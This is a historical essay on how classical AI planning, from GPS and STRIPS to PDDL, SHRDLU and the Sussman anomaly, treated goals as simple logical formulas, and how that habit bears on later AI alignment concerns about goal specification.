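# How classical planning shaped early assumptions about specifying goals for AI

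## What is a goal in a classical planner?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program works out a course of action before anyone acts on it. Classical planning, its most studied form, is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a known start to a stated goal. In its model, the effects of each action are certain and nothing else changes the world. Much AI research from about 1959 to the 1990s took this approach. Researchers wrote the goal as a logical formula, such as "block A is on block B", and focused on searching for a plan.

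AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue, became a research field much later than classical planning. One of its lasting concerns is that people may write down an objective in good faith that doesn't match what they wanted. One possible connection is that planning gave a generation of researchers the habit of treating the goal as the easy part. Judging whether it did requires knowing what a goal was inside a planning program.

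### States, operators and plans

A planner describes the world using predicates, which are named properties or relations that are either true or false of given objects. For example, on(A,B) is true when block A sits directly on block B, and clear(A) is true when nothing sits on A. A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment, written as the set of facts that are true. It is complete because planners treat any fact missing from the set as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption.

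An operator is a planner's description of an action. The usual format goes back to STRIPS, the planner that the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970 for the robot Shakey. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, gave each operator a precondition, which must hold before the action is possible, and two lists. The add list contains the facts that the action makes true. The delete list contains those that it makes false, or that nobody can vouch for any longer. Two operators are enough for stacking blocks. Slightly trimmed, they look like this in *Classical Planning*, a chapter in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*:

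| Operator | Preconditions | Add list | Delete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| move(b,x,y): take block b from x and put it on block y | on(b,x), clear(b), clear(y) | on(b,y), clear(x) | on(b,x), clear(y) |
| to-table(b,x): take block b from block x and put it on the table | on(b,x), clear(b) | on(b,Table), clear(x) | on(b,x) |

(The table always has room, so clear(Table) is always true and needs no tracking.) Applying an action a to a state s takes one line of set arithmetic:

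s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

That is, strike the deletions from s, then put in the additions. The goal condition is the formula that a final state must satisfy for a plan to count as a success. In the compact notation that Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, use, it is just another set of facts, G. A plan is a sequence of actions. It succeeds if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and if the last state contains the goal:

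final state ⊇ G

A goal is a partial description of a state. It lists some facts, and any state that contains them satisfies the goal, whatever else that state contains. *Classical Planning* gives the example of the state Rich, Famous and Miserable, which satisfies the goal Rich and Famous.

STRIPS itself was more general than this. Its goals were formulas of first-order logic, a language with variables and with equivalents of "some" and "all", and a theorem prover called QA3 tested whether the goal followed from the current description of the world. "Push a box to place b" became a formula meaning that some object is a box and is at b. Any box would do. (The textbook chapter has it that STRIPS goals could not contain negative conditions. The worked example in the 1970 note contains one, so the restriction seems to describe a later, tidied version.)

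Since 1998 the standard notation has been PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a committee drew up for a planning competition. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, meant it to express the "physics" of a domain: which predicates exist, which actions are possible, what the actions do. Advice on how to find a plan stays out. The operators go into a domain definition, and the start and the goal go into a problem definition, such as this one:

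```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects A B C Table)
  (:init (on C A) (on A Table) (on B Table)
         (clear B) (clear C))
  (:goal (on A B)))
```

The goal takes up one line. PDDL also allows "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists" in goals, but a problem often needs only a plain list of facts.

### Three blocks

That problem belongs to the blocks world, a toy domain of labelled blocks on a table. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, call it by far the most frequently used example in the planning literature since the 1960s. Each block sits on the table or directly on one other block, and a tower's position on the table doesn't matter. Three blocks therefore have 13 possible arrangements, which Helmert (2025) lists in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*: six with all three blocks in one tower, six with a tower of two beside a lone block, and one with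 every block on the table.

At the start, block C is on block A, and A and B are on the table. The state is the set {on(C,A), on(A,Table), on(B,Table), clear(B), clear(C)}, and the goal is on(A,B). A cannot move yet because clear(A) is not in the set. The first action is therefore to-table(C,A), which deletes on(C,A) and adds on(C,Table) and clear(A). The second action, move(A,Table,B), is now possible. It deletes on(A,Table) and clear(B) and adds on(A,B), which leaves {on(A,B), on(B,Table), on(C,Table), clear(A), clear(C)}. The plan succeeds because this set contains on(A,B).

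Two other arrangements also contain on(A,B):

| Final arrangement | Shortest plan from this start | on(A,B)? | on(A,B) and on(B,C)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on B, with C alone on the table | C to the table, A onto B | yes | no |
| C on A, A on B | C to the table, A onto B, C onto A | yes | no |
| A on B, B on C | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | yes | yes |

All three arrangements fully satisfy the goal condition on(A,B), even though a person might want C within easy reach or at the bottom of the pile. Adding on(B,C) to the goal, as the textbook version of the problem does, leaves only one of the three.

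Many planners look for the plan with the fewest actions, regardless of where it leaves C. From this start, a shortest plan leaves C on the table. If B starts on C and A starts on the table, the shortest plan for on(A,B) is a single move that leaves C under A and B.

The 1970 STRIPS note has a very similar example. A robot is at place a, object B is at b and object C is at c. The goal is that B be at k and that C not be at c. In the first part of the plan, the robot goes to c and pushes C to some place y, which is unspecified at first because the goal rules out only c. The robot must then be at b to push B. Since pushing C also moves the robot to y, the search sets y to b, and C ends up at b only because the robot needed to go there.

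### The frame problem

Moving A onto B changes A's position but not C's colour, and the operator lists above never had to mention colour. In ordinary logic, we would have to state explicitly that the colour stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two formulas, one for an object's colour after someone paints it and one for its position after someone moves it. If someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden, the formulas imply that it is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour. Ruling that out takes an extra formula, called a "frame axiom", and with M actions and N properties we need almost M × N of them. The frame problem is the problem of describing what actions do without also having to write out everything they don't change.

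STRIPS assumes that an operator changes only the relations it names, so every other relation carries over to the next state. An earlier system by Green treated planning as a single large proof, and it needed special axioms to establish, for instance, that objects stay put when the robot moves. Fikes and Nilsson avoided these axioms by taking the application of operators out of the logic. In the set formula, a fact on neither the add list nor the delete list survives, and PDDL keeps the same rule.

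The tradeoff is worthwhile when most actions leave most things unchanged, as in the problems classical planning concentrates on. Logicians have since found other solutions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved. Philosophers borrowed the name for the wider question of how a thinker could tell which of its beliefs an action bears on, and they still disagree about the answer.

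### Two silences

Under the STRIPS rule, a planner assumes that an operator has no effects beyond those it lists. The planner also treats any outcome the goal does not mention as unimportant. These assumptions are easy to confuse because both concern things left unstated, but the first is about the world and the second is about what somebody wants.

Suppose that the gripper scratches every block it lifts. If the operators do not list scratched(b) as an effect, the model wrongly predicts that block A will stay clean. Anyone who looks at the block can find this error and fix it by adding the missing effect. The model then correctly predicts that A will end up scratched, but the plan stays the same, because on(A,B) is true whether or not A is scratched. To learn whether the goal should also rule out scratches, one would have to ask the owner, since inspecting the blocks would not reveal it.

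*Classical Planning* counts 2ⁿ states for n possible facts, since each fact is either true or false, but 3ⁿ goals of the simple kind, because a goal can require a fact, forbid it, or not mention it. These goals cannot express "preferably not" or "only if there is no other way". The unmentioned facts include both those the goal's writer failed to think of and those the writer considered and does not care about.

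In the first example in the PDDL manual, a briefcase at home has a paycheck inside it. Its owner wants the briefcase and a dictionary at the office, and wants the paycheck to stay at home. Moving the briefcase also moves whatever is in it, and the operator correctly lists that effect. The goal therefore has to include the paycheck being at home as a third condition, alongside the two about the office. Without that condition, the shortest plan is to put the dictionary in the briefcase and take both to the office with the paycheck still inside.

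Writing such conditions into every problem is tedious, and Ghallab and colleagues offered an optional remedy called safety constraints. These are background goals that belong to the domain, and a plan must not end with any new violation of them. Their example forbids a software agent to delete files that have no backup on tape, though somebody still had to think of each constraint. The competition did not use the feature, and ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, a list of the language's successive definitions, shows that the version for the 2000 competition left it out.

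### Four assumptions

Planning researchers openly acknowledged most of their simplifications. *Current Trends in Automated Planning* (Nau, 2007) lists eight, including that the planner has complete knowledge of the state and that only the planned actions change it. Two of the eight concern goals. One is that the only kind of objective is to reach a goal state, which excludes states to avoid, constraints on the path to the goal, and utility functions (numerical scores for how good an outcome is). The other is that the planner works offline, for a goal fixed in advance. Nau writes that the eight assumptions together exclude most problems of practical interest.

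Nau and Ghallab, in *Measuring the Performance of Automated Planning Systems*, add that planning algorithms usually also depend on assumptions that are "tacit in the representation rather than explicit". Their concern was which problems an algorithm can handle. But the remark also fits the person who hands over the task, and who has to take a good deal for granted in order to put a wish into the form of a goal condition. At least four things, in fact:

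- *Expressibility*: the vocabulary at hand is enough to write down what someone wants. "A is on B" goes easily into on and clear; "the tower looks nice" does not.
- *Sufficiency*: whatever the goal condition leaves out does not matter. If the goal is on(A,B), block C may end up anywhere.
- *Checkability*: one can settle whether the goal condition holds without interpretation or dispute. Either on(A,B) is in the final set or it is not.
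- *Separability*: one can fix the goal before acting and apart from the means. The formula on(A,B) is there before any block moves, and it stays the same whether the plan takes two moves or twenty.

No planning researcher proclaimed as doctrine that goals can be expressed as formulas and checked mechanically. These assumptions are a reading of the formalism in hindsight, and one could fairly object that they read too much into a definition. Inside the model, both are true by construction. A goal condition is by definition a formula in the planner's vocabulary, and checking it is mechanical. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness*, describe following the actions in order, testing each precondition, and testing the goal at the end. The assumptions can be false only when somebody uses a formula to stand for something they want outside the model. Then even on(A,B)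 may need interpreting, for example when A hangs half over the edge of B and the next draught will bring it down.

The field also saw value in objectives other than reaching a state. Nau and Ghallab call reaching a state the simplest of several objectives, alongside conditions on the whole course of events, utility functions, and tasks to perform. Some of these would loosen the assumptions. A utility function, for example, could take C's position into account when ranking the three arrangements in the table above. But someone would still have to supply the numbers, and a scratch would still not affect the choice of plan unless the function scored it.

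## Where did the practice of stating goals as formulas come from?

STRIPS, which stated goals as formulas, grew out of two lines of work that met at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) around 1970. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, recall that Richard Fikes arrived in 1969 from Carnegie Mellon University, steeped in the methods of a program called the General Problem Solver. Nils Nilsson and his SRI colleagues had been working on logic and automatic theorem proving. STRIPS took its way of searching from the General Problem Solver and its formulas from the work on logic.

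### A desired object

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS) to study how people solve problems. Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* described it at the end of 1958. Allen, Hendler and Tate's 1990 anthology, *Readings in Planning*, opens its chapter on the field's beginnings with a paper on GPS.

GPS worked on three kinds of goal: transform one object into another, reduce a difference between two objects, and apply an operator to an object. The reference page *General Problem Solver* reproduces the start of a run whose task, in modern symbols, is to turn R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R. GPS compares the two expressions, picks a difference, and looks up in a table which rules can reduce that kind of difference. One rule swaps the two halves to move R to the right. Another removes the arrow by rewriting ¬P → Q as P ∨ Q. A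 final swap puts Q before P.

The goal in this task fixes every symbol of (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, so the program can check for success by comparing symbols. Whoever set the exercise supplied both the starting expression and the goal. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) first require a theory to predict how a problem solver performs on "specified tasks", which the experimenter was responsible for specifying.

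### Wanting to be at the airport

"Programs with Common Sense", which John McCarthy presented in 1958, proposed a program that would decide what to do by deduction from premises written in logic, and the goal was one of those premises. In the paper's example, somebody is sitting at a desk at home, has a car there, and wants to get to the airport. The premises include at(I,desk), at(desk,home) and want(at(I,airport)). Together with rules about walking and driving, they should let the program deduce do(go(desk,car,walking)), meaning that the first thing to do is walk to the car. McCarthy wrote all the premises by hand, including the goal.

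A predicate normally applies to objects, such as a desk, but this "want" applies to a statement. McCarthy commented in a revised version, *Axioms for the airport problem* (1983), that at(I,airport) is now "reified" (treated as an object) so that it can be something we want.

The logician Bar-Hillel criticised McCarthy's example in 1958, in *Discussion of the Paper*. He asked what "at" meant. If it meant being in the immediate neighbourhood of something, McCarthy couldn't chain such facts together as the example did, because everything would turn out to be near everything else. He also asked whether a taxi might be cheaper, whether the traveller might cancel the flight, and why the example left out time. Most of these objections were to the deduction, but the one about time also applies to the goal. Presumably the traveller wants to catch a plane, and at(I,airport) would be true even if the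 traveller arrived an hour after the plane had left.

McCarthy answered that "at" was only a convenient label for the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. He said the example was meant to help people think about kinds of reasoning, not to pose a practical problem. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex model, but maintained that the conceptual difficulties already arose in the small one and that complexity would be easy to add once they were solved.

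### A task as a theorem

Cordell Green's QA3, the theorem prover that STRIPS later used, did without "want". Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, posed a task as a conjecture that a suitable state exists. Suppose that an object is at b in the starting state s₁, and that pushing it from b to c produces a state in which it is at c. To get the object to c, the user asks QA3 to prove

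(∃s) AT(object1, c, s)

that is, there is some state s in which the object is at c. QA3 proves this by constructing such a state, and its answer is s = push(object1, b, c, s₁). Read as an instruction, the answer is a plan. If the object has to go on to d, the answer contains one push inside another, and the robot carries out the inner one first.

McCarthy had included a premise about somebody's wishes. Green's user types in the conjecture, and the logic doesn't represent anyone's wishes. Green suggests an optional predicate, WISHED-FOR, that could tie an action to a person, but he solves his puzzles without it. Any sequence of actions is acceptable if it leads to what he calls "a satisfactory state".

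Green found it hard to put problems into logic, and he names this as one of the first difficulties that users of his programs ran into. He calls his own version of a famous puzzle, in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb up to reach them, "an unrealistic axiomatization of this unrealistic problem". Several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and many of their versions produced no solution.

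These difficulties were mostly in describing the actions and the rules. The monkey's goal takes one line, (∃s) HAS(monkey, bananas, s), and Green doesn't discuss it. By a "good" axiomatization he meant one that led to quick solutions, not necessarily one that captured what somebody wants.

### Shakey and its English commands

SRI's theorem proving served a robot. Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. It had no arm, so it moved things by pushing them. Nilsson (1969), in *A Mobile Automaton*, reports a task that the first version of the system carried out, which was to bring three objects to a common place:

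(∃p,s) (POSITION(OB1,p,s) ∧ POSITION(OB2,p,s) ∧ POSITION(OB3,p,s))

QA3 used the first object's position, (3,5), as the common place and had the robot push the other two objects there. Taken literally, the formula requires three solid objects to be in the same spot. In a footnote, Nilsson admits that one could easily write less fortunate axioms for this task that would make QA3 fail.

Users didn't have to write such formulas. In *Talking with a Robot in English*, Coles (1969) describes ENGROB, a system whose six parts included a syntax analyser, a semantic interpreter, a model of the robot's surroundings and a theorem prover. Nilsson explains that ENGROB ordinarily turned an English command into a conjecture for QA3. For some simple commands, it skipped the theorem prover and called a routine such as the one for pushing. A person at the teletype could therefore set a goal without knowing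 logic, but only if the program could express that goal in predicates its builders had already chosen.

### "The obvious interpretation"

The 1970 note's formula for "push a box to place b" best shows how little room the goal took up. Nilsson and Fikes write it as

(∃u) (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u,b))

and add that the predicates have "the obvious interpretation". This is a logician's ordinary shorthand. It spares the reader a glossary in which BOX(u) means that u is a box, and nobody should mistake it for a theory of human wishes. Still, the formula and the command come apart in several places.

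Any box satisfies the formula, so a speaker who means the empty one or the nearest one has to say so. The formula also doesn't specify how close to b the box must be. Green explains that the routine for pushing in a straight line treated an object as a point at its estimated centre of gravity. Shakey's objects were roughly as big as Shakey, so a box "at b" could stick out well beyond b, perhaps into a doorway.

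The formula no longer contains the word "push." If a box is already at b, the formula is true from the start, so STRIPS finds no difference between the current state and the goal, and the problem counts as solved before the robot moves. The speaker may want exactly that, or may have been hoping to see a box pushed.

The formula also does not restrict what the robot may disturb on the way. In the 1969 system, Shakey normally stopped when it bumped into something, but the pushing routine had to override that response to push anything. If the box Shakey was pushing shoved a second box aside, the goal would still be true.

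Shakey's surroundings kept most of these questions from coming up. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes the first environment as "real, but contrived". To help the vision programs, the team built special boxes and wedges and painted them plain red, grey or white. They also chose floor tiles with no markings that the camera could detect, and lighting that almost eliminated shadows. These choices also meant that nobody there had to argue about what counted as a box.

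### Three tasks from 1971

By 1971 STRIPS was running, and Nilsson and Fikes published its results on three tasks. It combined the two lines of work to generate subgoals from a goal that a person had written. Suppose the robot is at a and the goal is ATR(b), "the robot is at b". The theorem prover tries to derive the goal from the facts about the present state and fails. STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as a GPS-style difference and looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue, such as going from some place m to b. That operator's precondition, that the robot be at m, becomes a subgoal, which is already true if m is a.

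The setting was a corridor with four rooms. The robot, three boxes and a light switch were all in the first room, and the switch was too high for the robot to reach.

| Task | Goal formula | Plan | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light switch | STATUS(LIGHTSWITCH1,ON) | go to box 1, climb on it, climb off it, push it to the switch, climb on it, turn on the switch | 113.1 s |
| Push three boxes together | NEXTTO(BOX1,BOX2) ∧ NEXTTO(BOX2,BOX3) | go to box 2, push it to box 1, go to box 3, push it to box 2 | 66.0 s |
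| Go to a location in another room | ATROBOT(f) | go to door 1, go through to the corridor, go to door 4, go through to room 4, go to f | 123.0 s |

Theorem proving took up nearly four-fifths of the total time. In the first plan the robot climbs a box and gets straight down again for no reason, which Nilsson and Fikes call "interesting but non-optimal" and put down to the way the search worked. The plan still satisfies the goal. It also leaves the robot standing on the box, since the goal doesn't require it to come down. (All this happened only in the model, because the real Shakey could neither climb boxes nor turn on switches.)

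The second task appears twice in the paper. An earlier worked example asks the robot to gather three boxes, and its goal formula puts all of them at one location x, much as in 1969. The version in the table requires only that box 1 be next to box 2 and box 2 next to box 3, so the boxes may form a row. Nilsson and Fikes call this version "more realistic". They noticed that a goal formula could represent a task poorly, and they improved this one in passing, without asking how to tell in general that a formula needs improving.

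### Easy to state, or taken as given?

Planning researchers may have believed that goals were easy to state, or they may have taken goals as given because they wanted to study search.

The evidence for the first reading is mostly what Fikes and Nilsson left out. Besides the "obvious interpretation", it includes the 1971 paper's list of future work, which covers better ways of choosing what to search next, plans with loops and branches, and a program that learns new operators, but not how to state goals. In 1993, looking back at their simplifications, they wrote that STRIPS had assumed that only one action could occur at a time, that nothing changed except through the planned actions, and that actions were in effect instantaneous. They also called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". Even in this critical review, more than twenty years later, they did not mention the goal.

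They did come close to defending one of the assumptions behind it, the sufficiency assumption. Shakey seldom ended up in exactly the state the plan predicted, so a second program monitored the execution. After each step it checked only the facts on which the goal and the remaining steps depended, which was a sensible way to avoid needless replanning. An exact match was unnecessary, they explain, because most aspects of a situation are irrelevant to a plan's success. If Shakey had knocked askew a box that the plan did not need, the monitor would have let the plan continue.

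Direct statements support the second reading. Newell and his colleagues wanted to explain performance on specified tasks, and McCarthy said that the airport was an example for studying reasoning. The Shakey project's objectives, which Nilsson reprints from a 1966 report, include solving "incompletely specified problems", which, according to a bracketed note, require the "creation of intermediate strategies and goals". The problems left open how to reach the goal, and STRIPS addressed this with subgoals.

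Coles's work also fits the first reading poorly, because people don't usually build a six-part system for a step they consider trivial. But ENGROB started from an English sentence and was not designed to check whether that sentence expressed what the speaker wanted.

However, the ground rules for the Shakey project make it doubtful that anyone set the question aside on purpose. When the team excluded a problem, they said so. In 1966 they ruled out delicate robot limbs, miniature computers and extensive research on visual pattern recognition, though they added that vision was still among the most important problems in designing such machines. The rules contain nothing similar about stating goals. Direct statements are stronger evidence than omissions, so the second reading has better support, but the question of whether a goal was well stated probably didn't come up.

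Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, warn that textbook readers may picture the pioneers at SRI moving confidently from questions to answers, when they were often confused. Students mostly saw the finished formulas, so they could have concluded that goals are easy to state, even if nobody at SRI believed it.

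## Why did the blocks world make goals look easy to state?

Many of the finished formulas that students saw were about toy blocks. "A is on B" is easy to write down, but much of that ease comes from the blocks rather than the logic. Someone who asks a helper to tidy a desk may find that the helper has a different idea of tidy, that a colleague still needed the papers, or that the drawer no longer shuts. The blocks world has none of these problems because its designers left out whatever could cause them.

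### A world made of its own description

Shakey's builders had to paint their boxes and choose their floor tiles so that a camera could match formulas to objects. A simulation needs no such preparation. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) described a program, later known as SHRDLU, that conversed in typed English about a table of toy blocks. Winograd wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its robot, which had one hand and one eye, existed only as a picture on a display screen and a list of facts such as (IS B1 BLOCK), (COLOR-OF B1 RED) and (SUPPORT B1 B2).

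People may disagree about whether a reddish-brown real block is red. In the blocks world, B1 is red because the list records it as red, so its color can't be vague. The list can't be mistaken about the color either, because there is no wooden B1 that could turn out to be brown.

Disputes about the outcome disappear too, because a user who disagrees with SHRDLU about where a block is must be mistaken. In an annotated sample conversation in Winograd's *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), the user types that there were five blocks to the left of the box, and the program replies that there were only four and names them. Winograd explains that the program checks any statement about basic properties such as location because it has complete information about them.

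The blocks world also has nobody besides the user who might object when the robot moves something. The user can say "the blue pyramid is mine", and the program accepts this and later uses it to answer whether the user owns anything in the box. The thesis has a similar example in which the user says which blocks they like. But Winograd never mentions ownership in his comments on the later commands.

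Winograd built such a small world because he thought it was impossible to separate people's use of language from the rest of their knowledge, and "clearly folly" to try to give a program all of that knowledge. By choosing a tiny subject, he could give the program fairly deep knowledge of it and study how grammar, meaning and reasoning work together.

### Asking for a steeple

SHRDLU translated English into PLANNER, a programming language for stating facts and goals. Its dictionary defined a cube as a block with equal dimensions. The phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" therefore became five lines, in which ?X1 and ?X2 stand for objects the program has yet to find:

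```
(GOAL (IS ?X1 BLOCK))
(GOAL (COLOR-OF ?X1 RED))
(GOAL (EQUIDIMENSIONAL ?X1))
(GOAL (IS ?X2 PYRAMID))
(GOAL (SUPPORT ?X1 ?X2))
```

The program picks a block, tests whether it is red, and continues down the list. If a line fails, the program goes back to its last choice and tries another object.

A command creates a chain of smaller goals. If the hand is holding B2 and the user wants it to grasp B1, the goal (GRASP B1) requires getting rid of B2, which requires putting it on the table, which requires finding an empty spot and moving the hand there.

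English is less exact than PLANNER, and Winograd put a lot of work into the difference. These are some of the phrases that could have gone wrong:

| Phrase | What is unclear | How the program settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "the pyramid" | The scene has three | Says that it doesn't know which one; later in the conversation, takes the one just mentioned |
| "on top of" | Touching, or anywhere above | Uses the context if it can, and otherwise offers the user both readings |
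| "pick up" | Lift, or put away | Lifts a single object; puts several objects in the box |
| "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" | Whether the pyramid or the block is already in its place | Finds no blue pyramid on a block, so looks for a block in the box |
| "steeple" | Not in the dictionary | Says so, and accepts a definition from the user |

The user defines a steeple as a stack that contains two green cubes and a pyramid, and then asks for one. SHRDLU clears a green cube, stacks the parts and reports "OK". So the program did not treat every request as clear, and users could add to its vocabulary. But they had to define new words using existing ones, and each unclear phrase had a short list of possible readings, all about blocks, so SHRDLU could not have handled a request for a steeple "a bit more graceful than the last one".

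The first command in the conversation is to pick up a big red block. A green block is on top of it, so the robot moves the green one elsewhere, lifts the red one and reports "OK". Moving the green block is a side effect, a change the agent causes that is not part of its stated goal. No one remarks on it because in this world no one cares where the green block goes.

Later the user asks SHRDLU why it moved an object, and keeps asking why. SHRDLU works back up its chain of goals: to get rid of the object, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a green one, to build the stack. Its last answer is "because you asked me to". A human helper might go on to guess what the stack was for, but SHRDLU's reasons end with the request.

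Winograd knew this, and called it a basic shortcoming that the program didn't treat conversation as communication between two intelligent people, each trying to work out what the other is "getting at". In his example, someone says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" means the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, and the bottle if they have just asked for the furniture polish. The hearer can tell only by considering what the speaker is trying to do. SHRDLU had one rudimentary rule of this kind. If the user's earlier sentences already answered one reading of a question, the program chose a different reading.

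### The Sussman anomaly

The best-known puzzle in the blocks world came out of work by Gerald Sussman, who had helped to implement PLANNER at MIT. Sussman (1973), in *Progress Report*, describes HACKER, a program that wrote small programs for moving blocks and repaired them when they failed. The user gave it a desired final state, such as

(ACHIEVE (AND (ON A B) (ON B C)))

The puzzle, now known as the Sussman anomaly, combines this goal with the start from the earlier example, where C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The three-move plan given there (C to the table, B onto C, A onto B) is the shortest possible because each block has to move at least once.

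A planner that deals with one condition at a time can't find this plan. Suppose it begins with on(A,B). It moves C to the table and A onto B, which makes the first condition true. To make on(B,C) true, it must lift B, so it has to take A back off, which undoes the first condition. The planner puts B onto C and then has to put A back onto B.

Starting with on(B,C) is worse. One move puts B onto C, but C is still on A, so A is at the bottom of a tower of three. The planner has to take the whole tower apart to free A, and once A is on B, it has to take A off again to get B back onto C.

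| What the planner works on | Moves | Number |
|---|---|---|
| on(A,B) first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| on(B,C) first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| both together | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

The shortest plan begins with a step towards on(A,B), stops to achieve on(B,C), and then finishes on(A,B). Neither condition is hard to achieve by itself, and the difficulty comes from treating them as separate tasks.

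Researchers responded with better ways of organising the work. HACKER "protected" each condition it achieved so that it could detect a later step that undid it. Tate (1974), in *Interacting Goals in Problem Solving*, drew each condition's "holding period", the time it had to stay true, as a bar along a time line. In the five-move plan, the bar for on(A,B) begins after the second move and the third move breaks it. Waldinger (1981), in *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously*, proposed making a plan for one condition and then modifying it to achieve the other. Here that means inserting "B onto C" between the two moves of the plan "C to the table, A onto B".

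All three remedies leave the goal as it is. The "interacting goals" on(A,B) and on(B,C) are compatible and interfere only on the way to the final state. Nau (1993) traces the interest in the puzzle mainly to the quality of the best plan that earlier planners could find. Only one of the 13 possible arrangements satisfies the goal, so there is no question about which tower the user meant. The puzzle is a very good test of search, partly because its goal is unambiguous.

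The wording of a goal did matter in one case in Sussman's report. His blocks had sizes, and he calls having space for another block a "much fuzzier concept" than having a clear top. In his example, A and B both have to go on C. The program first puts A in the middle of C, the most stable place, which leaves no room for B, so it then pushes A to the edge.

HACKER was then supposed to detect that it had moved A twice in a row and change the first goal from (ON A C) to (ON A C PACK), which puts A at the edge straight away. The original goal did not specify A's position on C, which was a small failure of the sufficiency assumption. But the position mattered only because it interfered with another stated goal. Sussman treated the problem as a bug in the program, and he had not yet written the code to repair it.

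### Goals that arrive already written

The blocks world soon became widely used. MIT's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, addressed to the United States military's research agency, has separate headings for vision and the blocks world, vision outside it, SHRDLU, and HACKER. Textbooks took up the three-block puzzle, and lecturers still found it useful long afterwards. Cardiff University's course notes, for example, write out the start and the goal in predicates and then show two orders in which a planner might tackle the conditions. Students are given the goal as part of the question and learn why a simple method may produce a poor plan.

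From 1998 the planning competitions turned this arrangement into a public contest. Entrants receive a PDDL problem file that already contains the goal, and their planner has to solve it. *Software Architecture for Next-Generation AI Planning Systems* (Graef and Georgievski, 2021) reports that researchers have traditionally evaluated planners on benchmark domains, most of them invented for the competitions. It mentions restoring a power supply as one of the few that seem to come from the real world. Researchers typically build planners to demonstrate speed and plan quality, and the best planners can produce plans of hundreds of steps almost at once.

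Fixing the goals in a competition makes sense, because if one team could read "deliver the parcel" as "leave it with a neighbour" and another could not, nobody could compare their planners. But fixed goals also affect what is worth working on. A team may win with a faster search, but it would presumably get no credit for a program that asks whether the parcel should arrive dry.

Graef and Georgievski found little evidence that people use planners widely and continuously outside research, except perhaps in games. They suspect software engineering problems, because planners are hard to install, combine and maintain. They don't blame badly stated goals, and they define the goal state as simply describing "the goals of the user". The philosopher John Pollock comes closer to the issue in *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (1998). He says that planning had found practical applications only in narrow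 domains where the goals are fixed and people can prepare all the relevant information in advance. In that respect the applications resembled the test problems.

### The two faces of a word

A goal that is easy to state about blocks may be hard to state about other things, and few people would have denied this if asked. Philip Agre, who earned his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist, offers an explanation of how researchers could still overlook the difference. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he argues that a technical word in AI has an everyday meaning and a formal meaning, and that researchers need both.

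A program that plans a shopping trip impresses people because they know what it is to plan one. It would impress them less if its author had described it with a made-up word. But the program exists only because somebody has also defined planning as an operation on data structures, which makes the work precise. The everyday meaning of "planning" makes that work seem to be about shopping.

Once a word has proved useful in one domain, researchers apply it to others. Agre describes techniques that pass from story-telling to engineering design, medical diagnosis and shopping. A word's formal meaning is easy to transfer because it includes so little about any particular subject. Agre adds that a designer who applies it to a new subject may have to make quite unreasonable assumptions, often without realising it.

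The choice of early domains made this easier. Agre points out that theorem proving and puzzles are tasks in which the symbols capture everything about the objects that could ever affect the result. A theorem on paper and a theorem in a computer's memory are, for the purpose of proving it, the same thing. He finds the same confusion between symbol and thing in diagrams of the blocks world, where the blocks have "A", "B" and "C" written on them. A robot in a kitchen would first have to work out which cup is the one that its program calls CUP3. (Agre knew the convention from the inside, having written a blocks-world program of his own.)

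Agre's main examples are "planning" and "knowledge", but he lists "goal" among the words that belong with planning, and his argument applies to it too. In everyday use, a goal is something a person is trying to bring about, often for further reasons and sometimes without a clear idea of what it will look like. In the formal sense, it is a condition such as on(A,B). With toy blocks, the two senses are so close that the difference hardly matters. If researchers then apply the word to hospitals or offices, they bring the formal definition with them, but without the conditions that made it adequate for blocks.

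The AI researcher Drew McDermott had complained about such words two decades earlier, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He objected to programmers giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A programmer who uses such a name assumes what they ought to show, and is the person most likely to be misled by it. McDermott suggested renaming the part G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it did what the old name implied. He called these names "wishful mnemonics", a phrase that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later took up and that is also the title of a 2023 blog post.

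His test works well on the five lines of PLANNER above. Each begins with GOAL, which makes the program look for a fact that fits the pattern. It doesn't mean that anyone wants the cube to be red, and the name G0034 would work equally well. Winograd notes that he replaced some of the program's symbols with more understandable ones for his readers, which also made the code look more like English than it was.

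### How far the explanation goes

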